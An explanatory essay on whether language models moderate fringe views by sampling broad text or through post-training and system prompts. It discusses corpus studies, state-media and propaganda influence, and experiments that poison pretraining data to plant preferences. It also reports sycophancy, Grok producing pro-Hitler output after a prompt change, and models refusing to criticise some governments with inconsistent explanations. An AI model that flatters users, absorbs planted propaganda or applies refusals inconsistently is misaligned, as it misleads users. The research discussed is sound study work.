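# Whether language models moderate fringe views by sampling broad human text

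## The claim, its terms and how a chatbot is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of human writing and then turn them into chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On contested questions of politics, science and morals, these chatbots usually give mainstream answers. They seldom volunteer conspiracy theories or programmes for revolution, although the internet has plenty of both. One explanation is that a model trained on a very wide range of authors reproduces their mix of opinions, and extreme opinions are a small part of that mix. A competing explanation is that developers reward some answers and discourage others in the later stages of training.

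The subject reached a wide public in the spring of 2026. On 3 March, Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, published an essay called "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" in his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, credits him with the word "technocratising" for what language models do to public debate. Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts and editors to ordinary people, and that language models move some of it back. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes the essay at length and gives its reasoning. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and the essay reasons that partisan or false output is hard to reconcile with that aim and carries legal and reputational risks. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence*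 (2026) made a similar commercial argument later that month. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams expects an effect only "at the margin" and thinks that an immigration policy closer to voters' wishes would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

None of this is about broad sampling. A company with a commercial motive to make its output accurate can choose its training text carefully, reward accurate answers afterwards, or write instructions into the finished product. Williams's account of the public also counts against the sampling explanation, because he describes the populist views that social media exposed as widespread. A model that faithfully reproduced the public's mix of opinions would voice those views often, whereas a technocratising model voices them less often than the public does.

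Other commentators trace the moderation to the training text. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that chatbots converge on one view of reality because their developers train them in the same way on very similar text. Hvylya reports that Williams built on this argument. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, a short commentary on a Financial Times analysis of March 2026, partly credits sources such as Wikipedia. Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, comes closest to the sampling explanation when he writes that AI learns from nearly everything people have written, but in the same sentence he also cites a capacity for rational thought and a tilt towards sources that elites find credible.

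Matthews's main example shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Users of X asked Grok whether a woman shot dead by an immigration officer in Minneapolis had been trying to run him over, and Grok answered that she had not. Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar replies. But the question was about an event recorded on camera, and models that interpret the footage correctly will agree whatever opinions their training text contained. Hanania similarly argues that two intelligent people with the same sources and an honest interest in the truth will differ less than two people picked at random. Mainstream answers to factual questions may therefore follow from the evidence, without any sampling of opinions. Evidence alone cannot settle questions of value, such as whether the state should execute murderers, so those questions are the best test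 of the sampling explanation.

### How developers make a chatbot

A language model first learns from a body of text called a corpus. Developers collect web pages, books, reference works and computer code, remove duplicates and material they consider low quality, and decide how much weight to give each kind of source. The corpus is therefore already a selection from what people have written.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. No one labels which statements are true or which opinions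 are reasonable at this stage.

The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not yet converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with an assistant built on it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and the calendar, in text that resembled scraps of an old web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, replied to the same words in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. A base model has no settled speaker, so the opinions it expresses can depend on the opening. For example, it may continue an opening that resembles a newspaper editorial with one view and an opening that resembles an anonymous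 forum post with another view of the same question.

Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. Lambert sorts it into three methods. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they continue the next-token training on example conversations where an assistant replies well. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples. Someone has to write or choose the example answers, so the model also learns whatever stance those answers take on a contested question.

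Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that raters or a grading model rate more highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them, which is one way a company's written rules can shape the chatbot's behaviour.

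According to Lambert, training on example dialogues adjusts the model one token at a time towards a particular text, while preference training judges whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid. He describes the main product of preference training as style, meaning warmth, tone and layout. On political questions, however, style is hard to separate from stance. A rater who likes a careful, balanced tone will tend to prefer an answer that sets out two sides over one that takes a side, and so unintentionally changes the opinion the model expresses. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so optimizing it too hard distorts the model, and developers need ways to limit the optimization.

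Lambert's remaining method is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, and successful attempts raise the probability of similar ones. A program can't verify an answer to whether abortion should be legal, so this stage can affect political answers only indirectly, for instance by making the model reason at greater length before it replies.

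The last stage is the system prompt, a text that the company running the chatbot places before each conversation. It can change the chatbot's answers without changing its weights. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes how researchers recreated the feature on X that has Grok explain a post, and found it more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. By removing X's instructions one at a time, they traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, which brings in pages that were never in the corpus. A finished chatbot's answers reflect the combined effect of every stage, so mainstream answers alone do not show which stage produced them.

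### Rare, extreme and unsupported views

In its plainest sense, a fringe view is one that few members of a stated population hold. People also use "fringe" for views far from the middle of some scale, which are better called "extreme", and for views that the evidence contradicts, which are better called "unsupported". These senses look interchangeable because some views fit all three, such as the belief that a secret society runs the world's governments.

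Whether a view is rare and whether it is unsupported are separate questions. In most years since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans have told pollsters that crime was rising across the country, but recorded crime fell in most of those years, so a common belief was usually unsupported. In geology, a rare view was largely correct. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. A language model trained on the geological literature of 1930 that reproduced the balance of opinion in it would have played down his idea, whose central claim turned out to be right.

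A view can also be rare without being extreme. Choosing legislators by lot is a rare proposal that belongs to neither end of the usual left–right scale. If 40 per cent of people are at each end of an issue and 20 per cent are in the middle, the moderate position is the least common.

Whether a view is rare also depends on which people one counts, and when. The opinion that private citizens should be free to own handguns is common in the United States but unusual in Britain. Matthews recalls that the American network CBS fired its correspondent Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could make the same remarks without trouble, because the mood of the country and its news organisations had changed. A corpus gathers text from many countries and decades, so its mix of views need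 not match the opinion of any present-day public.

Research on languages shows that the choice of population matters in practice. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six studies indicating that governments that control their country's media already influence language models through the training data. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same team's account for general readers, notes that the same political question can get very different answers in two languages. A government's line may dominate the text available in its own language but be scarce elsewhere. *Are you there Grok?*, an essay in The Argument on AI as a centralising technology, reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. The journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp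 in several languages, and found liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. The two results can both be true, since one concerns attitudes to governments and the other moral values, and 15 questions are few. But they do show that a chatbot doesn't simply give each user the local majority's opinion.

The sampling explanation concerns only how rare a view is. Copying the proportions of a body of text favours whatever views are common in it, and a common view may be false, extreme, or normal only in the places that produced most of the text.

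### What it means to moderate a view

The word "moderate" is also ambiguous, because it is used for at least five different findings. A chatbot may express fringe views less often than some group of people or body of text does. It may express a smaller variety of views, whatever their average, which is called narrowing here. Its average or most frequent view may shift, though not necessarily towards the centre. It may hedge or decline to answer. Finally, it may change what its users think.

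An invented example shows how narrowing differs from shifting. Suppose answers to a political question are placed on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and the five positions have shares of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 per cent in a body of text. The average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.9. A model whose answers fall 0, 10, 80, 10 and 0 per cent has narrowed, because its average is still 0 but its spread has halved. A model whose answers fall 15, 50, 25, 10 and 0 per cent has shifted, because its average is −0.7 but its spread, at a little over 0.8, has hardly changed. This second model never gives the far-right answer, and it gives the far-left answer three times as often as the text does. A researcher would therefore call it moderating if they tested only for far-right statements, but radical if they tested only for far-left ones.

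It is also unclear whether "the centre" means expert opinion or the median voter's views. The Financial Times column of March 2026 argued that language models favour both expert consensus and moderate views, a claim that the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) disputed. Experts and the median voter agree on many questions, but where they differ, a model cannot move towards both. Williams's argument concerns the experts. In the study that the Oxford Internet Institute describes, researchers asked several models to improve people's social media posts while keeping their meaning. The rewritten posts tended to lean further towards gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and further against atheism and the death penalty, which does not neatly fit a move towards either experts or the median voter.

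A chatbot that hedges expresses fewer fringe views because it expresses fewer views of any kind. If it answers every question about immigration with a list of considerations on both sides, it has expressed neither a fringe view nor a mainstream one. Its default behavior is also weak evidence of what it can do on request. As The Argument concedes, a user can have a chatbot build the strongest case for almost any position. Findings that chatbots rarely express fringe views are nearly always based on answers to neutral questions from users who have revealed nothing about themselves.

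Whether a model changes the user's mind is a further question, which only an experiment with people can answer. A shift in a model's text need not lead to an equal shift in readers, who may ignore a centrist answer or be moved by an argument included only for balance. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models and compared their changes of opinion with those from four earlier Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a sample of citizens discusses policy and answers the same survey before and after. The researchers found that the models had substantial influence.

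Researchers often give a model a political questionnaire and report its average score, which can also mislead readers who take a score near zero as a sign of centrism. Suppose the questionnaire has 50 statements, each scored from −2 to +2, with half worded so that agreement is left-wing and half so that agreement is right-wing. Quite different respondents would average zero.

| How the model responds | Average score | Spread across statements | Same statement asked again | Statement reworded to its opposite |
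|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle position every time | 0 | 0 | Same position | Same position |
| Picks among the five options at random | Near 0 | About 1.4 | Position varies | Position varies |
| Strongly agrees with everything | 0 | 2 | Same position | Position flips |
| Firmly left on half the topics, firmly right on the rest | 0 | 2 | Same position | Same position |
| Declines, and the researcher enters a zero | 0 | 0 | Declines | Declines |

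A model that answers at random is easy to mistake for a centrist. On a test of 50 statements, its average score falls within 0.4 of zero about 95% of the time. Asking about each statement several times and in opposite wordings reveals such a model, as well as one that agrees with everything. An average is weak evidence of moderation in any of the five senses unless it is reported with the spread, the repetitions and the number of refusals.

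### The sampling account in four premises

With the terms fixed, the explanation from broad text can take an exact form. Pick a question and a population in which some view is rare. The sampling account then needs four premises:

1. Broad text holds few fringe views. Among the passages in the corpus that bear on the question, only a small share express the rare view.
2. A model reproduces that mix. After pretraining, the probability that the base model gives to each view is close to the view's share in the corpus.
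3. Drawing from the mix gives mostly mainstream answers.
4. Later training leaves this intact. The finished chatbot expresses each view about as often as the base model would.

Suppose that 3 per cent of the relevant passages defend the rare view. If all four premises hold, about 3,000 of every 100,000 users who ask the question neutrally will receive an answer that defends that view. Read strictly, the account therefore implies that fringe answers are uncommon but appear at roughly the same rate as in the text. A chatbot that never gave one would be more moderate than its corpus, and something other than sampling would have to explain the difference.

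The premise about the corpus concerns amounts of text, which don't measure how many people hold a view, since frequent posters contribute more text and people who never write contribute none. If fringe views are scarce in the corpus, the reason matters. Developers may have collected text so broadly that mainstream views outnumber fringe ones, or they may have favoured encyclopedias, newspapers and journals. Hanania mentions this second possibility, and The Argument treats it as basic to the technology. Only the first is an effect of breadth. The two explanations have different implications for adding much more unfiltered forum text, which would make the corpus broader but less selective.

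Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the mix of opinions in its training text because the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions. For example, writers might complete a phrase with one opinion nine times in ten and with the contrary opinion once in ten. A model that gives the majority opinion a probability of 0.90 incurs an average penalty of 0.33 (in natural logarithms). If it gives that opinion 0.99, the average penalty rises to 0.47, because the penalty is much larger when the contrary opinion appears. However, the model learns the proportions of continuations given the words so far. A view with a 3 per cent share of all relevant passages may therefore have a majority share of those that open in the vocabulary of a conspiracy forum.

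That qualification also applies to the step from the mix to the answers. The step is simple arithmetic for a neutral question but can fail for a loaded one. It also depends on temperature, a setting that makes the choice among possible continuations more varied when raised and more predictable when lowered. At a low temperature, the most common continuation is chosen more often than its share of the mix, so the output can be more uniform than the mix.

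If one premise is false, chatbots may still be moderate, but their moderation must have some other source. This is clearest for the premise about later training. Even if the corpus were moderate and the base model copied its mix of views exactly, the sampling account would be wrong about chatbots if post-training replaced that mix with another.

### The post-training account and its branches

The rival explanation holds that post-training and the developer's instructions mainly determine the views a chatbot expresses. Its defenders can accept the sampling explanation's claims about the corpus and the base model, and dispute only that the mix of views survives later training. The Argument combines the two explanations. It cites overlapping training text and also states that developers explicitly coach models in post-training to follow mainstream expert opinion, hedge and avoid fringe positions.

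Post-training could change the views a model expresses in three ways. It could narrow them, so that a model whose base version gave varied answers to a question now gives nearly the same one every time. It could shift them in a direction that depends on the raters, the written rules and the example answers. It could also make the answer depend on who is asking, through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) found that all five chatbots it tested tended to agree with opinionated statements, though to different degrees.

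Narrowing removes rare answers along with other variety, so it produces moderation only if the remaining answer is mainstream. A shift can move a model towards the centre or away from it. Sycophancy works against moderation when the user already holds a fringe view, and Matthews calls it his main reservation about his own thesis. A defender of the post-training account therefore has to say which of these effects dominates and under what conditions. Otherwise the account would fit both a chatbot that moderates its users' views and one that encourages their fringe views, and no observation could count against it.

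The most discussed case in this debate, Grok in July 2025, fits both explanations. Elon Musk's xAI, which had set out to build an alternative to "woke" chatbots, told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew many of the changes. Hanania concludes that intelligence itself sets limits, because a system cannot accept just any picture of political reality and still be worth using. The Argument attributes the limit to the training text, because all later training builds on a model that learned from a largely liberal corpus. Yet nothing suggests that Grok's corpus changed that week. New instructions were enough to move it from mainstream answers to Nazi ones, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that whatever comes after pretraining leaves the mix of views intact, and its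 return to mainstream answers followed a decision by xAI. Not every attempt to shift Grok's politics ended this badly. The Argument cites a New York Times analysis which found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy while its answers on social questions still leaned left.

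## Whether the training text is itself moderate

The sampling account's first premise is that few of the passages about a question in a corpus express the fringe view. A direct test would need an open corpus, a way to find the passages on each question, and a judgement of how rare or extreme each passage is. Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish their corpora, so researchers study the open ones. The most detailed count sorts political text into left and right but doesn't measure how much of it is fringe.

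### Who writes the text and who selects it

People who write more count for more in a corpus than they would in a poll, which counts each respondent once. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets about national politics in its sample. The most prolific political posters were also about twice as likely as other users to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. In a hypothetical town of 1,000, if 30 people hold a fringe view and each post 20 times a month, while the other 970 each post once, the 3 per cent who hold the view write 38 per cent of the posts.

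Besides social media, training text includes newspapers, encyclopedias and textbooks, whose editors leave fringe views out or report them without endorsing them. These sources make the mix more moderate, so the balance depends on how much of each source a developer uses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the proportions for Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 models. About 97 per cent of its documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and less than 0.1 per cent come from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia makes chatbots calmer, as MediaCat suggested, volume is unlikely to be the reason. However, developers can repeat a source they value, and Wikipedia also has an indirect influence through quality filters.

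In these filters, simple rules discard pages that are too short or too repetitive, a language detector removes pages in unwanted languages, and a classifier then scores what remains. Graf and colleagues note that developers typically train the classifier on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. When Graf and colleagues ran web pages with reader comments through Dolma 3's filters, about 7 per cent passed, although the language detector removed some of the others.

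In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt an early filter of this kind, which OpenAI had described for GPT-3, and applied it to American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not track other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources. That filter is now several generations old, but developers still use the same principle.

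A quality classifier scores how well a text is written and does not measure how many people share its opinions. It may keep a well-written manifesto and discard a misspelt post that says what most voters think. Filtering could still reduce the share of fringe views if the people who hold them tend to write badly or on sites that the rules exclude, but that reduction would come from selecting text rather than from sampling it broadly.

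### Counting left and right in open corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gives a detailed count of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents in training data. The researchers chose three model families whose pretraining texts do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew large random samples, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. For OLMo 3 they also examined the post-training data. Two open language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document according to its vocabulary, its positions and the aspects of an issue it covered.

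| Text | Use | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3 pretraining, more heavily filtered | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
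| Example dialogues | OLMo 3 post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs (for DPO) | OLMo 3 post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six. Only about 2.5 per cent of post-training documents have political content, compared with 5.4 per cent of pretraining documents, but that content is much more one-sided.

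The table offers little evidence that filtering creates the lean. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pretraining texts. Within OLMo 3, the heavily filtered Dolmino has a slightly lower ratio than Dolma. In the previous generation, OLMo 2, the filtered text had the higher ratio, at about 3.1 compared with 2.8 in the rest.

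The classifier makes many mistakes. On 2,923 American news articles that human experts had rated, it identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the rest neutral. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83 per cent of the time, and its right-leaning labels 80 per cent. It did better on 145 political documents from OLMo's training text, where it identified 81 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed more left-leaning texts in both tests, the true lean may be larger than the table shows.

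False alarms are harder to estimate. The classifier wrongly gave a political label to about 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be far lower, because it flagged only 6 per cent of Dolma 3 in total. But neutral pages are so numerous that even a 1 per cent error rate on them would account for around a sixth of the flagged documents.

As a second check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the politically slanted documents came from. Of the documents they could match to an outlet, between 80 and 86 per cent came from left-leaning ones. This adds little, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, so drawing equally from every outlet would have given 79 per cent.

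The labels are a bigger problem for studying fringe views, because they record whether a text leans left or right but not how extreme it is. A call for a slightly higher minimum wage and a call to abolish private property both count as left-leaning, so a corpus with twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text could contain almost no fringe views or a great many. The neutral label covers both centrist writing and writing that has nothing to do with politics, so the 94 per cent of Dolma 3 labelled neutral is not evidence of a moderate majority. The analysis discards all neutral text. When the researchers grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic, and only 658 documents fell into a group about government and elections.

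Ceron and colleagues also recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They scored each policy from −1 to 1 by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of both. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59. Documents were almost evenly divided on restricting migration, with 234 in favour and 280 against, a score of −0.09. A model that copied this mix exactly would favour restricting migration in 46 per cent of the answers that took a side. So on some contested questions, even a model that accurately reproduced the mix of views in its training text would have no clear mainstream answer.

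Ceron and colleagues compared the text with the models using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to the models in six wordings under twelve sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination. Across the eight policies, the average correlation between the text's stances and the models' was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in line. For the OLMo 3 base model, the correlation was 0.92 with Dolma and 0.91 with Dolmino. It was 0.96 after training on example dialogues and 0.93 after preference training. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, but less strongly. They infer that the match between data and model is largely in place by the end of pretraining.

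This is the best evidence available that a model's political leaning begins with its corpus, but it has weaknesses that aren't apparent from the high correlation. Each correlation rests on eight points. Falcon 2's is also 0.88, but its margin of error runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's, at 0.66, was not statistically significant. The four pretraining texts are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as its own. The researchers stress that the result is associative, so it does not establish that changing the data would change the model.

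Correlation also ignores how strong the stances are. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three policies and a model scored 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, the correlation would be perfect, although the model would be four times as one-sided as its text. Post-training could well have made OLMo 3 more one-sided in this way, because the example dialogues take significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text on five of the eight policies, and the preference pairs do so on three. The study's results are therefore compatible with pretraining text that determines which side a model takes and post-training that strengthens its stance, which would contradict the premise that post-training leaves the mix of views intact.

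### What a different corpus does

An experiment can show more than a correlation because the researcher chooses the training text. In an early experiment from 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news or partisan Reddit posts. The models' scores on a political questionnaire mostly moved towards the leaning of the added text, though usually not by much. Neither model was a chatbot, so the experiment tested only the effect of pretraining text and doesn't show how much of such a shift would remain after post-training.

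Talkie is a more drastic case, because its developers trained it only on text from before 1931. In 2026 The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, which has compared moral beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981, to 25 models, including Talkie. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor who wrote about the results, the survey's two scales run from traditional and religious to secular values, and from an emphasis on survival and collective needs to one on self-expression. Jurnalul, a Romanian news outlet, reports that nearly all the models gave progressive and secular answers, some more so than Sweden. Talkie was the notable exception. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, quotes The Economist's description of Talkie, which rated God as extremely important, said it was very proud of its British citizenship, and expressed a firmer belief in law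 and order than any frontier model in the test. Jurnalul reports that its answers were still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries.

Few readers in 1930 would have found these opinions extreme. Talkie seems to reproduce what was ordinary among published writers at the time, which supports the idea that models absorb the views in their text. It also shows that broad training text doesn't guarantee moderation by today's standards, since a model that faithfully sampled everything published before 1931 would still express views that are now unusual in much of Europe.

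The modern models raise a similar difficulty, because a model more secular than Sweden is not reproducing the average opinion of humanity. The cause could be post-training or the overrepresentation of some countries and classes in the corpus. The Economist's comparison cannot separate the two, because commercial chatbots differ from Talkie in size and post-training as well as in the age of their text. Tunguz notes that DeepSeek R1 is very close to GPT-4o on the map and far from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model from R1's own developer. He concludes that choices in training and alignment predict a model's values better than the laboratory it comes from. If the two DeepSeek models share much of their pretraining text, which seems likely but is not public, something else must have moved them apart.

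### State media in the corpus

Governments that control the press can change the available text far more than any experimenter could. Waight and colleagues measured this in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of those searched and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the term.

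Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest of the text had spread across the web, where it looks like the work of many independent writers. This seriously weakens any argument that broad sampling moderates fringe views, because collecting from more sites helps dilute a single author's opinion only if the other sites are not copying that author.

The same team then tested the effect on a model. They gave Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training, additional pretraining on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or a random selection from CulturaX. Every version then went through the same standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original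 model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Because only the added text differed, the experiment is evidence that pretraining affected the answers, and the effect lasted through at least one form of post-training. Waight and colleagues caution that they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train commercial models.

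Their audits of commercial chatbots show less clearly which stage of training is responsible. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and in 75 per cent of cases found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government. On subjects unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, chatbots' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. State-influenced training text would produce this pattern, but it could also arise in part if developers put less effort into post-training in some languages than in English.

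Later work suggests that language influences more than one generation of models. Messing, a co-author of the Nature study, reports that newer models complete phrases typical of state media considerably more often than the models in the original tests, which date from 2023 and 2024. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model, so switching languages may change a chatbot's answers more than switching to a competing chatbot would.

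A separate finding is that models are more reluctant to criticise some governments than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten commercial models for critical flyers and poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian internet address, so Australian law does not explain the difference. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an example from the study in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's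 leader.

The refusals are hard to attribute to sampling. Base models don't consistently refuse requests, so this behaviour almost certainly comes from post-training or from filters around the model. It is less clear why refusals are more common for some countries. The corpus may associate criticism of the Thai king with prison, or the developers may have weighed legal risks. The Oversight Board examined only outputs and says it cannot determine the cause. The models' own explanations are also unreliable, since some cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised others. Criticism of Xi Jinping is not a fringe view in English-language writing, so refusals in English are unlikely to result from its being rare in the corpus.

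### Topics that fringe writers dominate

The premise that the corpus is moderate is weakest when people who reject a claim see no reason to write about it. For example, a rumour might claim that a disused mine hides a store of chemical weapons. Believers have written 90 web pages about it, and ten pages, mostly from local newspapers, dispute it. The rumour is very rare in a corpus of billions of documents, but if a user asks about the mine, faithful sampling from the text that discusses it would favour the rumour nine times out of ten.

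The hard cases are obscure or recent claims, and claims in languages with little text online. Famous conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were a hoax, are a poor guide to these cases because people have written many rebuttals of them. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and used mostly in one country. According to ABC News, they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots in this way.

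Other researchers believe that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous quantities, is trying to influence language models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues that the network doesn't need human readers, since language models can pass its claims on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English-language articles in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single release of the archive holds around 2 billion pages, so the network is still a tiny part of it, but its share of the text on a minor subject of interest to Russia could be far larger. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models, but most of them are too recent for it to have tested this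 on a large open base model.

DFRLab did test an older example, an article that the Russian state broadcaster RT published in January 2023 promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Non-Russian outlets had reported little on the subject. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence, the model continued the article almost word for word. This shows that filtering had not removed the text from the model's training data. It does not show how the model would answer a neutral question about the laboratories, because the article's opening sentence is a heavily loaded prompt.

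A large number of pages in a web archive does not guarantee that a model will reproduce their content, either. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the same model to reproduce any of its content. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them.

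Controlled experiments give some idea of how planted text affects a model when it does get through. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on a corpus that contained a trace of text favouring one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The base models came to prefer the favoured brand. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary chat and safety dialogues unrelated to the brands, and in the two largest models less than 15 per cent of the effect remained. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found more persistent effects in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Three of the four kinds of tampering they tried still had a measurable effect after post-training, although they had altered only a tiny fraction of the pretraining data.

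The results are compatible, since an effect can shrink greatly and still be measurable. Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a preference between car makers is not a political belief. But if planted political claims fade in the same way, a chatbot's mainstream answer on a subject that propagandists dominate would come more from post-training than from the breadth of its training text.

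## Why sampling from text is not the same as averaging opinions

A corpus with few fringe passages leads to few fringe answers only if the base model reproduces the corpus's mix of views and answers drawn from that mix are mostly mainstream. The sampling account assumes both, but either can fail even when a model has learned its text very well.

In an invented example, writers on some question each hold one of three views. View A accounts for 70 per cent of the passages about the question, view B for 25 per cent, and view C, the fringe view, for 5 per cent. Each writer states only their own view, which takes one word.

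### A guess about who is writing

The opening of a document affects how a base model continues it because the opening is evidence about who is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build their account of base models on this idea. They call such a model a mixture of personas, and write the probability of a continuation as a sum over the possible states of its author. For views, and slightly simplified, the formula is:

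P(view | context) = Σ P(view | author) × P(author | context)

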